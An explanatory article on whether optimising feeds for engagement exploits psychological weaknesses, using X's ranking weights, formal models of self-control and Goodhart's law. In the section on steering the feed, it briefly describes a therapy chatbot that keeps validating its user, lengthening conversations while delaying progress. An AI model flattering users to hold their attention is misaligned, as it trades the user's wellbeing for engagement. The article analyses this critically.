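# Does optimising for engagement exploit human psychological weaknesses? Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

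## Engagement as a proxy for benefit to the user

Social media feeds, video apps and chatbots select what a person sees next, and the companies that run them tune that selection to raise engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like or a comment, and also counts continuous measures such as watch time and dwell time (how long someone lingers on a post). Critics argue that software tuned this way learns to exploit predictable limits of human attention and self-control. Many of them see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

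Most large platforms depend on advertising revenue. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, notes that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these metrics represent attention they can sell. Engagement is therefore close to the company's actual goal, but it is at best an indirect sign of benefit to the user.

### How a feed ranks posts

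X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its For You feed, which makes it the easiest example to follow. In the description that X (2026) released with the code, the system first gathers candidate posts from two places: accounts the user follows, and the rest of the platform, where a similarity search looks for posts that match the user's past engagement. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, mute its author, report it and so on. A weighted sum turns those estimates into one number:

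score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The system gives positive weights to actions such as liking and sharing, and negative weights to muting, blocking and reporting. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author filling the screen, it shows the posts with the highest scores. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through X's August 2026 code, the model makes about sixty predictions for each of a few thousand candidate posts, and the system selects 35. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined Twitter's 2023 code release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use. Platforms differ in which actions they include and how they weight them.

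*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports the main positive weights in the August code: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, puts the August weight for marking a post "not interested" at −43.2. Suppose three posts compete for the top of one reader's feed. The weights are X's and the probabilities are illustrative.

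| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Not interested (−43.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.227 |
| A clear explanation of mortgage rates | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.257 |
| An insult from a politician the reader dislikes | 2% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.337 |

The insult scores highest, although it is the post the reader is least likely to like. Most of its score comes from the 8% chance of a reply (0.08 × 5 = 0.40), and an angry reply counts the same as a friendly one.

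Small changes reorder the list. If the predicted chance of "not interested" were 1% instead of 0.4%, the insult would score 0.078 and fall to last place. In the August code, X also adds 15 to the reply weight for an author's original posts when the reader and author follow each other, a rule the table leaves out. With that bonus, the friend's photo scores 0.527 and moves to the top.

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done, and rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. As JOPR points out, the weights therefore don't mean that one copied link counts as much as forty likes.

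Companies also change the ranking rule, using A/B tests to choose among versions. *A Framework for Ranking Content Providers Using Prompt Engineering and Self-Attention Network* (2024) describes a typical test. Engineers added a new signal to a content recommendation system for a treatment group of users, left a control group on the existing system, and compared the two over seven days. Their metrics included likes and dislikes, the conversion of "cold" users into customers, and how reliably people kept returning. They also listed trustworthiness and fairness of opinion among the things to measure, so an A/B test can in principle assess more than engagement. But Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) observe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in practice platforms use such tests to find the rankings that best retain users. Companies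 keep a change if it raises the chosen metric, whatever the reason it does so, and after many rounds these changes largely determine the feed.

Ranking by predicted engagement does increase how much people use a platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feeds ranked on more than predicted engagement and the chronological ones still had some quality filters. The experiments also measured only the people reading, not the people posting.

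### What behaviour can and cannot measure

Platforms rely on behaviour because it gives them enormous amounts of data without their having to ask users for it. Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute note that platforms do run surveys but put far more emphasis on predicted engagement because it generates much more data. When X shows a survey, its code places it at slot 12 of the feed, while everything else the user does in the session already provides data.

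A platform has no direct record of how much its users benefit. Whether an hour of video was worth watching depends on what it displaced, how the person felt afterwards and perhaps what they remember a month later, and almost all of that happens off the platform. So the company optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. One can write any proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, which is the part of the proxy that does not come from the goal. Someone who watches a cooking video to the end probably wanted to watch it, and that part of watch time tracks the goal. Someone who watches a fourth hour of clips at two in the morning also adds to watch time, but perhaps without benefiting.

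Milli and colleagues describe ranking by engagement as optimising for revealed preference, meaning what a person appears to want, judging by their behaviour. The alternative is stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. There are reasonable grounds for relying on behaviour, since people describe worthier tastes than they have, and users who return more often to one feed than another give some evidence that they prefer it. Cooper and Arnao respond with the example of a party guest who had hoped to eat better but empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking, which the host takes as a request for more. Economists have formally modelled this conflict by giving each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. People can often tell the two kinds of preference apart in their own case. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences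 in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the content that tends to draw engagement from the content they thought an ideal feed should put first.

The chips example also illustrates what critics mean by a psychological weakness: a predictable pattern in which a person's behaviour departs from what that person endorses on reflection. Someone who watches trashy television and is content, on reflection, to have done so has no weakness in this sense. The pattern must be predictable because a ranking system works by prediction and can't use a lapse that nobody could foresee. A lapse that recurs under the same conditions appears in the data as a high probability of engagement, just as enthusiasm does.

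Some signals are more exposed to this than others. Narayanan warned in 2023 that optimising for implicit actions, such as pausing on a post while scrolling, amplifies content that people cannot help staring at even though they would never share it. He was pleased that Twitter's formula apparently left such predictions out. X's August 2026 code includes them, with a weight of 0.004 per second of predicted dwell time. At face value, a predicted thirty seconds would add 0.12 to a post's score, more than a third of what the insult earned in the table. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, outlined further work on predicting how long users view posts and whether they read them to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X has not explained how much those predictions will count. Finishing a post may be a better sign of interest than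 pausing on it, although people also finish posts that infuriate them.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Concern about proxies long predates social media feeds. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a past statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it for control. For example, a government might notice that a measure of the money supply moves with the outcome it cares about, and start using that measure to guide policy. Banks and borrowers then change their behaviour, and the old relationship no longer holds. Critics later cited Goodhart's law against the Thatcher government, which tried to run monetary policy using targets of this kind.

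The American psychologist and social scientist Donald Campbell had reached much the same idea independently, and versions of his law date back to 1969. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". His example was school testing. Achievement tests can be a good guide to what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence, but once the scores become the aim, they stop being a good guide and the teaching gets worse.

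The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar, who had put it in similar terms the year before.

Campbell's version fits feeds best, because it covers damage to the activity as well as to the measure. If X rewards replies, people who want an audience will write posts that fish for replies, which is the feed's equivalent of teaching to the test. X has evidently noticed this, because in November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, predicted replies no longer count when the system ranks a labelled post, though Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this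 was on. X also raised the penalty for "not interested" in steps, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. These repeated adjustments suggest that X does not fully trust its proxy.

None of these formulations is a theorem. Goodhart wrote "tend to", and Strathern's sentence gives neither a mechanism nor a threshold. Later writers have classified the ways a measure can fail and proved that it must fail under certain conditions, and much depends on those details.

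### Three versions of the claim

People who say that engagement optimisation exploits human weakness may mean any of three things:

- (a) Engagement and benefit to the user sometimes diverge.
- (b) Optimisation favours exploiting psychological weaknesses wherever doing so raises the metric.
- (c) Any behavioural metric, pushed hard enough, must end in exploitation.

Hardly anyone disputes that engagement is an imperfect proxy for benefit to the user. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon wrote early on, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, that the big recommender systems optimise for metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about". More recently, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when users chose the values they wanted in their feeds, the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. A study of 715 X users, summarised in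 Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), also found that the For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. The dispute is over how much harm this does. Vendrov and Nixon originally wrote of addiction and political radicalisation, but in 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". Seeing posts that clash with their stated values also does not necessarily harm users.

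Claim (b) is about the direction of the pressure. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues argue that content algorithms "systematically exploit human social-learning biases", because those biases predict what people will look at. Amanda Agan and colleagues add that biases show most in fast, intuitive behaviour, so an algorithm that learns from such behaviour will reproduce them. The paper behind the 715-user study also describes friction between users' stated preferences and their angry replies as "exploited by engagement-maximizing algorithms", in a passage that 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes.

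Milli and colleagues raise the main doubt, arguing that most of the research does not separate exploitation from deliberate choice. Emotional posts may get more engagement because people chose to follow emotional accounts. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, although many researchers had suspected the site's recommendations of leading them there. Even when a ranking shows angrier posts than a chronological feed of the same accounts, users might have picked those posts themselves if they could choose post by post. To establish exploitation, a study has to show that the extra engagement comes from behaviour the users themselves would disown.

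Claim (c) is the literal reading of Strathern's sentence, which some writers accept. Hoskin called Goodhart's law inescapable, and the historian of science Mario Biagioli has said that all research metrics are bound to be abused. Claim (c) covers every behavioural metric, so a single one that stayed harmless under heavy optimisation would refute it. Cooper and Arnao think better designs already exist but aren't used because competition is weak. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that about a hundred more people working on the problem could solve much of it within a few years.

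Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that win engagement by provoking anger. Bier said that the company had boosted predicted replies to friends' posts the month before, and that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. No published data supports that figure. If he is right, it supports (b), because the old weights favoured provocation, and counts against (c), because X reduced ragebait by reweighting the same behavioural signal. A defender of (c) would say that a month is a short time, and that people who post for attention have yet to adapt to the new weights.

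## Why time on a platform can rise while its value to the user falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to extend the example of a party host who refills the bowl of potato chips a guest has been eating from. The host means well, and refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad. In the model, the host is a platform that picks from an enormous stock of content and sees only how much of it people consume.

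### The two phases of a session

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while system 2 is reflective and looks ahead. The labels come from psychology, but here they are only shorthand for the two decision-makers. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, a contestable choice.

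The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe the session:

- v, the value: the average benefit that system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- W, the outside option: what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere.
- q, the span: the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the moreishness: the probability that an item makes system 1 take one more, whatever system 2 wants.

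When an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. System 2 decides whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. This divides the session into the time the user wants to spend and the extra time after that.

The wanted phase lasts until system 2 wants to stop. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item adds v and subtracts W, so the expected total is (v − W)/(1 − q). Moreishness doesn't affect this phase, because system 2 would have carried on anyway.

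The overrun starts when system 2 wants no more items. If the last wanted item didn't appeal to system 1, the user leaves at once. With probability p it did, and the user takes at least one unwanted item. The probability of taking at least two is p², and so on, so the expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). System 2 gets no value from these items, however good they are, and the user gives up W for each one.

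Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it takes the overrun into account. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and time on the platform and value to the user are both zero.

The platform uses session length as a proxy for utility. In the first formula, 1/(1 − q) is the part of the proxy that comes from what the user wants and p/(1 − p) is the discrepancy, but the platform observes only their sum.

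### Equal sessions with unequal value

Suppose an item is worth twice what the user could get elsewhere, so v = 2 and W = 1. In the first five rows below, the span stays at 0.8 and only the moreishness rises. The last row has a longer span and no moreishness.

| Span q | Moreishness p | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
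| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose engineers test a series of changes that make a feed more moreish. Sessions grow from 5 items to 6, then 9, then 10, and every test looks like a success. But the user is getting less out of the feed, because each extra item is unwanted and takes a unit of their time. After one more change of the same kind, the user quits and session length falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users, but offer no data to support this.

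In this family of cases, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. While the user still gains something from visiting, the platform can lengthen the session by making the content slightly more moreish, so engagement peaks only when the visit is no longer worthwhile. Equal increases in p also add more items to the session as p rises. Going from p = 0 to p = 0.5 adds one item, and so does the much smaller step from 0.8 to 5/6.

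In the two rows with ten-item sessions, one user gets nothing from the visit and the other gets 10, the best result in the table. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish between them. If sessions get longer over time, it also can't tell why, because a longer span and greater moreishness both lengthen sessions.

In practice, moreish content is often more enjoyable too. The paper covers this with a dial z that raises moreishness and value together. Set p = z and v = 2 + z, and keep q = 0.8 and W = 1:

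| z | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.905 | 14.5 | 0 |

At first, raising z makes sessions longer and the user better off. Utility peaks near z = 0.55 and falls back to its starting level by z = 0.8, when sessions are almost twice as long. Engagement peaks just above z = 0.90, where utility is zero. Session length rises smoothly throughout, so it doesn't show when utility starts to fall.

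This case also counts against a simple ban on moreish content. The best setting for the user has a moreishness of 0.55, because the content is good enough to justify some overrun. How much moreishness to accept depends on how much value comes with it. If v rose by less than 0.2 over the full range of the dial, with the other numbers unchanged, the best setting would be zero.

### Which content makes engagement mislead

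Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations of p, q and v that the available content can produce. Engineers can't see those three numbers. They can only adjust things like topic and format and watch how session length responds, so they don't know where on the manifold each change takes them.

The paper proves that if the content that maximises session length differs from the content that maximises utility, it must be more moreish than the utility-maximising content, or have both a longer span and a lower value per item. If it is no more moreish, users spend no more time in overrun, so the extra time must come from a longer wanted phase, which requires a longer span. Since users then want more items and waste no more time in overrun, but still end up worse off, each item must be worth less.

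Only greater moreishness involves a lapse of self-control. The paper's example of longer span combined with lower value is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With v = 1.3, q = 0.9 and p = 0, the session lasts 10 items and the user gets a benefit of 3. A concise version with v = 2 and q = 0.8 would have given them 5 in half the time. The user of the padded series acts sensibly throughout, because they need the information and the platform has served it in this form. So a gap between engagement and benefit isn't enough to show that anyone's weakness is being exploited.

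*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In its model, most users like popular content, a minority likes niche content, and the platform has to learn which group each user belongs to. Users pick the best option they are shown or leave, but optimising for engagement can still greatly reduce their utility. The paper's remedy is to show riskier items that users might value highly alongside the popular ones. If the platform is patient enough, this brings both utility and engagement close to their best possible levels.

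Engagement can also be a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views might just be the best. Their general condition is that no content is very moreish and that all of it has roughly equal value. If moreishness never exceeds α and value always lies within β of some typical v₀, then by maximising engagement the platform costs the user at most

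2β × (length of the utility-maximising session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, β = 0.1, v₀ = 2 and a best session of five items, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a possible utility of around 5. If moreishness can go as high as 0.8, the bound rises to 9.4, which is more than the total possible utility, so it guarantees nothing useful. In the model, then, behavioural metrics don't always fail, contrary to a strict reading of Goodhart's law. When the stock of content is salad-like, the platform can maximise engagement and do little harm. The model can't settle whether real feeds are like that, so field studies of self-control are needed to find out.

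A platform can change its feed's moreishness, span and value by mixing sources. If each slot draws at random from several kinds of content, the feed's moreishness, span and value are the weighted averages of theirs. The paper applies this to reminders to take a break, which it treats as having low moreishness, low value and high span, since a reminder doesn't satisfy anyone's appetite for content. Suppose one slot in ten is a reminder with no moreishness, no value and no effect on the appetite. In the feed with p = 0.8, sessions fall from 9 slots to about 8.1 and utility rises from 1 to about 1.9. In the feed with p = 0, the reminders bring no benefit, and utility falls from 5 to about 4.4.

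Some experimental evidence supports the idea that an interruption returns control to system 2. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared gradually intensifying visual and haptic effects with a plain pop-up that prompted people to stop scrolling, in a seven-day field study of 104 users of short-video apps. The pop-up worked better, and it helped people with low self-control most, as one would expect from the model. The paper treats this difference between people as a lead for further research, and a week is too short to show whether they learn to dismiss the prompt.

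### Good intentions and profit motives

The platform described so far has no advertising to sell and would maximise the user's utility if it could measure it. It fails because it relies on revealed preference, and changing the owner wouldn't fix this. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an independent browser plug-in that re-ranked someone's feed by their past activity would also have to favour whatever engaged them, because it would have no better information.

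*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models profit-seeking platforms that each choose how addictive to make their service. More addictiveness makes the service less worth joining but makes each further minute more attractive to someone who has joined. In one version of the model, a long-run self decides whether to join and short-run selves decide how much attention to give. If the consumer has plenty of attention to spare, a monopolist raises addictiveness until joining is barely worthwhile, the same zero-utility point as in the table. A helpful platform that misreads its users can therefore leave them no better off than a selfish one that reads them perfectly.

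Whether competition between platforms helps the consumer depends on how scarce attention is. If it is so scarce that the consumer would give a monopolist all of it anyway, the monopolist gains nothing from addictiveness and sets it to zero. With a rival, each platform becomes more addictive to win a larger share of the same hours, and the consumer ends up worse off. If attention is plentiful, a rival gives the consumer an alternative, and addictiveness stays the same or falls.

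The source of revenue also matters in these models. In Ichihashi and Kim's analysis, platforms that earn only from a price unrelated to usage set addictiveness to zero. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) likewise finds that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content when that content goes together with more time spent. A platform funded by subscriptions has no such incentive unless network effects keep people there. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models two platforms that each choose how much harmful but engaging content to show. It warns that campaigns to raise users' awareness of such content can benefit everyone and still increase the dominant platform's market share.

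Subscriptions remove a motive for maximising viewing time, but a subscription service can still mistake hours watched for how much its customers like what they watch. It could then make its content steadily harder to stop watching, and would discover the mistake only when people cancelled.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The sudden exit depends on system 2 anticipating the overrun. For this, users don't need to know p, q or v, only roughly how worthwhile a typical visit is, which they can learn from experience. But what they have learned goes out of date as the feed changes. Suppose someone's expectations date from when moreishness was 0.5, and it is now 0.9. They expect a utility of 4 but get a session of 14 items and a utility of −4, and this may happen several times before they adjust. Without good foresight, then, utility can fall below zero, and engagement is a worse guide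 to it than the basic model suggests. Links sent through other apps also weaken the safeguard, because the user starts watching before system 2 can decide against it.

The basic model also assumes that items are independent draws and that interest ends abruptly. An appendix to the paper replaces the abrupt end with value that fades by a constant factor per item. Suppose the first item is worth 2, each later one is worth a fifth less than the one before, and W is still 1. With no moreishness, the user watches four items and stops. As moreishness rises to about 0.11, the average session lengthens to 4.1 items, then drops to 3.1 because system 2 plans to leave one item earlier to reduce the risk of getting stuck. The pattern repeats with higher peaks each time. At the last and highest peak, p = 5/6, the average session lasts six items, utility is zero and the user is on the point of quitting.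 The curve is messier than in the basic model, but its highest point would mislead engineers in the same way.

Neither version accounts for how content seen today might change a user's desire for more tomorrow. Kleinberg and colleagues give this as their reason for using the term "moreishness" rather than "addiction", in which past consumption alters what a person gets from consuming and from abstaining. If heavy use builds a habit, a user may find it hard to leave a platform even after realising that it isn't worth the time.

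The least realistic assumption is probably that the platform observes only session length. Real platforms also observe who comes back. Users differ in how much their time is worth elsewhere, so they would not all quit at once. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, someone whose time is worth 1 elsewhere stays until moreishness reaches 5/6, but someone whose time is worth 1.5 leaves once it passes 0.625. Between those two points, the average session among the remaining users keeps getting longer, but a platform that also counted its users could notice that those with more valuable alternatives had left.

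Data on return visits are more encouraging than the model's worst cases. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared longer and shorter sessions on a platform, using nine cut-offs between 2 and 38 minutes. At every cut-off, people came back sooner after longer sessions, by a median of about 2.7 hours at the 20-minute cut-off. If most long sessions had lasted longer than users wanted and left them with regrets, users with foresight should have stayed away longer afterwards. But the comparison is observational. Keen users may both stay longer and return sooner, and a bad habit would also produce quick returns. The same analysis found that a lot of shallow browsing was often a misleading predictor of long-term retention, while saving items and engaging deeply with varied content predicted it better. So even a company that cares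 only about keeping its users has reason to give some kinds of activity more weight than others.

### When users choose from a menu

A feed with autoplay presents one item after another, whereas a page of thumbnails makes the user choose. Choosing interrupts system 1, but the page also gives system 1 several previews to react to. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to include this by having the user scan the options and take the first that appeals to system 1. If each of d options has a probability p of appealing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^d. With p = 0.2, that is 20% for one thumbnail and 67% for five. A longer menu also benefits the user by giving system 2 better options. In the paper's calculations, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. But the paper also constructs a case in which a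 longer menu makes a wary user choosier, so that the user watches less and gets more out of it.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which item the user picks instead of how long the user stays. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

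choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight that a user gives to enrichment when choosing. In the paper's simulations it is typically about 0.25. With that weight and some invented values, an evening's options might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour biopic | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular-science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
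| Cat videos | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Scrolling on another app (outside option) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |

If the platform recommends only the biopic, the user leaves to scroll elsewhere and gets an enrichment of 1. Recommending only the cat videos gives the user 2, and recommending only the science show gives them 6. But if the platform shows the science show and the cat videos side by side, the user picks the cat videos. In most recommendation models, an extra option can't hurt because the user is free to ignore it, but here adding the cat videos lowers the user's enrichment from 6 to 2.

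The paper considers a platform that knows everything except which outside option is available at the time. It proves that the best policy is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user turns it down. The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the user could be doing. If the same user has an exam to revise for, and revision has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, revision scores only 3. Every item on the platform scores higher, so the user would choose any of them over revising, and the platform does best by recommending nothing.

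Anwar and his co-authors tested the policy on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, and it beat four simpler rules in every scenario they reported. Contrary to what critics of engagement might expect, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by ratings or by pure enrichment when the platform's content was on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, because it kept users away from something worse. When the platform's content was more tempting and less enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks or by ratings drew users away from better things to do.

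They also ran the policy on MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and which they then chose, so the team had to simulate the offers and choices. They also assumed that temptation doesn't affect the ratings. The result shows only that the method works if the model is right. The approach also suits Netflix or YouTube better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same thing.

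### What it takes to steer the feed

In all of these models, the user can choose or leave but doesn't try to train the algorithm. Many people do, by scrolling quickly past things they would rather not see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm updates its estimate of the user's preferences after every interaction, so the feed adapts during the session, which Kleinberg and colleagues' model excludes.

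Suppose there are two kinds of item, one more rewarding and one more tempting. If the tempting kind holds the user's attention twice as long, the user has to refuse it more than half the time before it stops being the algorithm's better bet. Refusing has a cost, because the tempting item is usually worth something. When other users' tastes have already tilted the algorithm towards tempting content, refusal pays only for someone who looks far enough ahead. The required horizon, in interactions, is

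reward of the better item / (reward of the better item − reward of the tempting item)

With rewards of 10 and 8, the user must plan more than 5 interactions ahead, and with rewards of 10 and 9, more than 10 interactions. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, although less is at stake each time. To users who don't look that far ahead, taking what the algorithm offers seems best, and the algorithm learns to offer more of it. Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating its user may hold longer conversations while delaying progress, and the user has to decide whether to accept a less pleasant session now to get a more useful one later.

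A small button for signalling disinterest, such as X's "not interested" option, shortens the horizon even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because the user can send the signal without giving up the tempting item altogether. With rewards of 10 and 8, a tempting item that holds attention twice as long, and a click that lowers the user's reward by 1, the horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali's result assumes that users know which items are good for them and that the algorithm interprets their behaviour correctly, so the 3.5 figure applies to an ideal button.

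## When raising a proxy stops serving the goal

Kleinberg and colleagues' model covers one way engagement can mislead, through lapses of self-control in a feed. Other researchers have studied proxies in general, asking when raising a measure stops helping and when it starts to do harm.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

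Regressional failure comes from selection alone. Picking the options with the highest proxy scores partly means picking those whose scores most overstate their value. Suppose a platform promotes the hundred videos with the longest average watch time. Most of them are probably good, but some made the list partly by chance, perhaps because many viewers left them running while cooking. As a group, the hundred will be better than average but not as good as one would expect from their watch times. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental kind of failure because it affects every inexact measure.

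In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. If people who use an app for forty minutes a day are happier with it than people who use it for ten, a company may conclude that more is better and build an app that people use for five hours. That rule may have been too simple, with an error too small to notice between ten and forty minutes. Or five hours of use may have a different effect because the app starts to replace sleep instead of television.

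Causal failure happens when the action that raises the proxy breaks its link with the goal. One of the paper's examples is a developer who builds so many windmills in a windy area that they change the wind. On a video site, starting another video is a sign that the viewer wants to watch it. Once the company turns on autoplay, the next video starts by itself, so the number of videos started goes up whether or not anyone wanted to watch them.

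Adversarial failure involves other people with goals of their own, such as the creators who fish for replies on X.

These failures often occur together. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) point out that regressional and extremal failures are problems of inference, while causal and adversarial failures involve someone changing the world. A feed can fail in all four ways because it both selects from existing posts and changes what people do.

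A psychological weakness can contribute to any of these failures. It raises engagement without raising benefit, so it accounts for part of the gap between the two, and because it recurs, a platform can select for content that triggers it. For example, ranking by watch time will favour a cliffhanger that keeps people up past midnight. As sessions get longer, unwanted viewing may make up more of the total. Autoplay removes a moment when viewers might have stopped, and creators learn to end every episode on a cliffhanger.

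### How large discrepancies affect the goal

The harm done by selecting for a high proxy score depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, meaning how often very large values occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this by modelling the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. It represents optimisation pressure as selectiveness, where the optimiser keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores, say the top 1%, and it examines how much of the goal those options deliver. Most of the paper assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption.

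The mildest case is the one in which goal and discrepancy both follow a bell curve, where values far from the average are extremely rare. Let a be the variance of the goal (a measure of how widely it is spread), b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when a is larger than b and selection is strict,

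expected goal ≈ (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × the lowest proxy score accepted

With variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, the fraction is 4/5, so the goal rises by about 0.8 for each extra unit of proxy. The table applies the same bell curves to a stock of videos. The average video has a proxy score and a benefit of 0.

| Videos selected | Average proxy score | Average benefit | Correlation within the selection |
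|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top 10% | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.64 |
| Top 1% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.53 |
| Top 0.01% | 8.9 | 7.1 | 0.42 |

The correlation keeps falling because the remaining videos have similar proxy scores, and the small differences between them reveal little about benefit. In Strathern's terms, the measure has become a worse measure, but the benefit keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

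The fraction also depends on the covariance c between benefit and the discrepancy. If the videos with the strongest pull also tend to be the better ones, with c = 1, the fraction falls to 0.71, because the discrepancy accounts for more of each high score. With c = −1, it rises to 1. It can turn negative only if the discrepancy varies more than the benefit does. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so selecting for engagement lowers benefit. In that case, optimisation did not cause the problem, because engagement was already negatively correlated with benefit.

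The result changes when large discrepancies are more common. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, in which each further unit is rarer by a constant factor. As selection gets stricter, average benefit rises for a while and then levels off, at 0.90 if the average discrepancy is 0.1 and at 0.66 if it is 0.5. It levels off because once the lowest accepted score exceeds 1, no item can reach it on benefit alone. Raising that score further removes the same proportion of items at every level of benefit, so the average doesn't change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, meaning that further optimisation is useless but does no damage.

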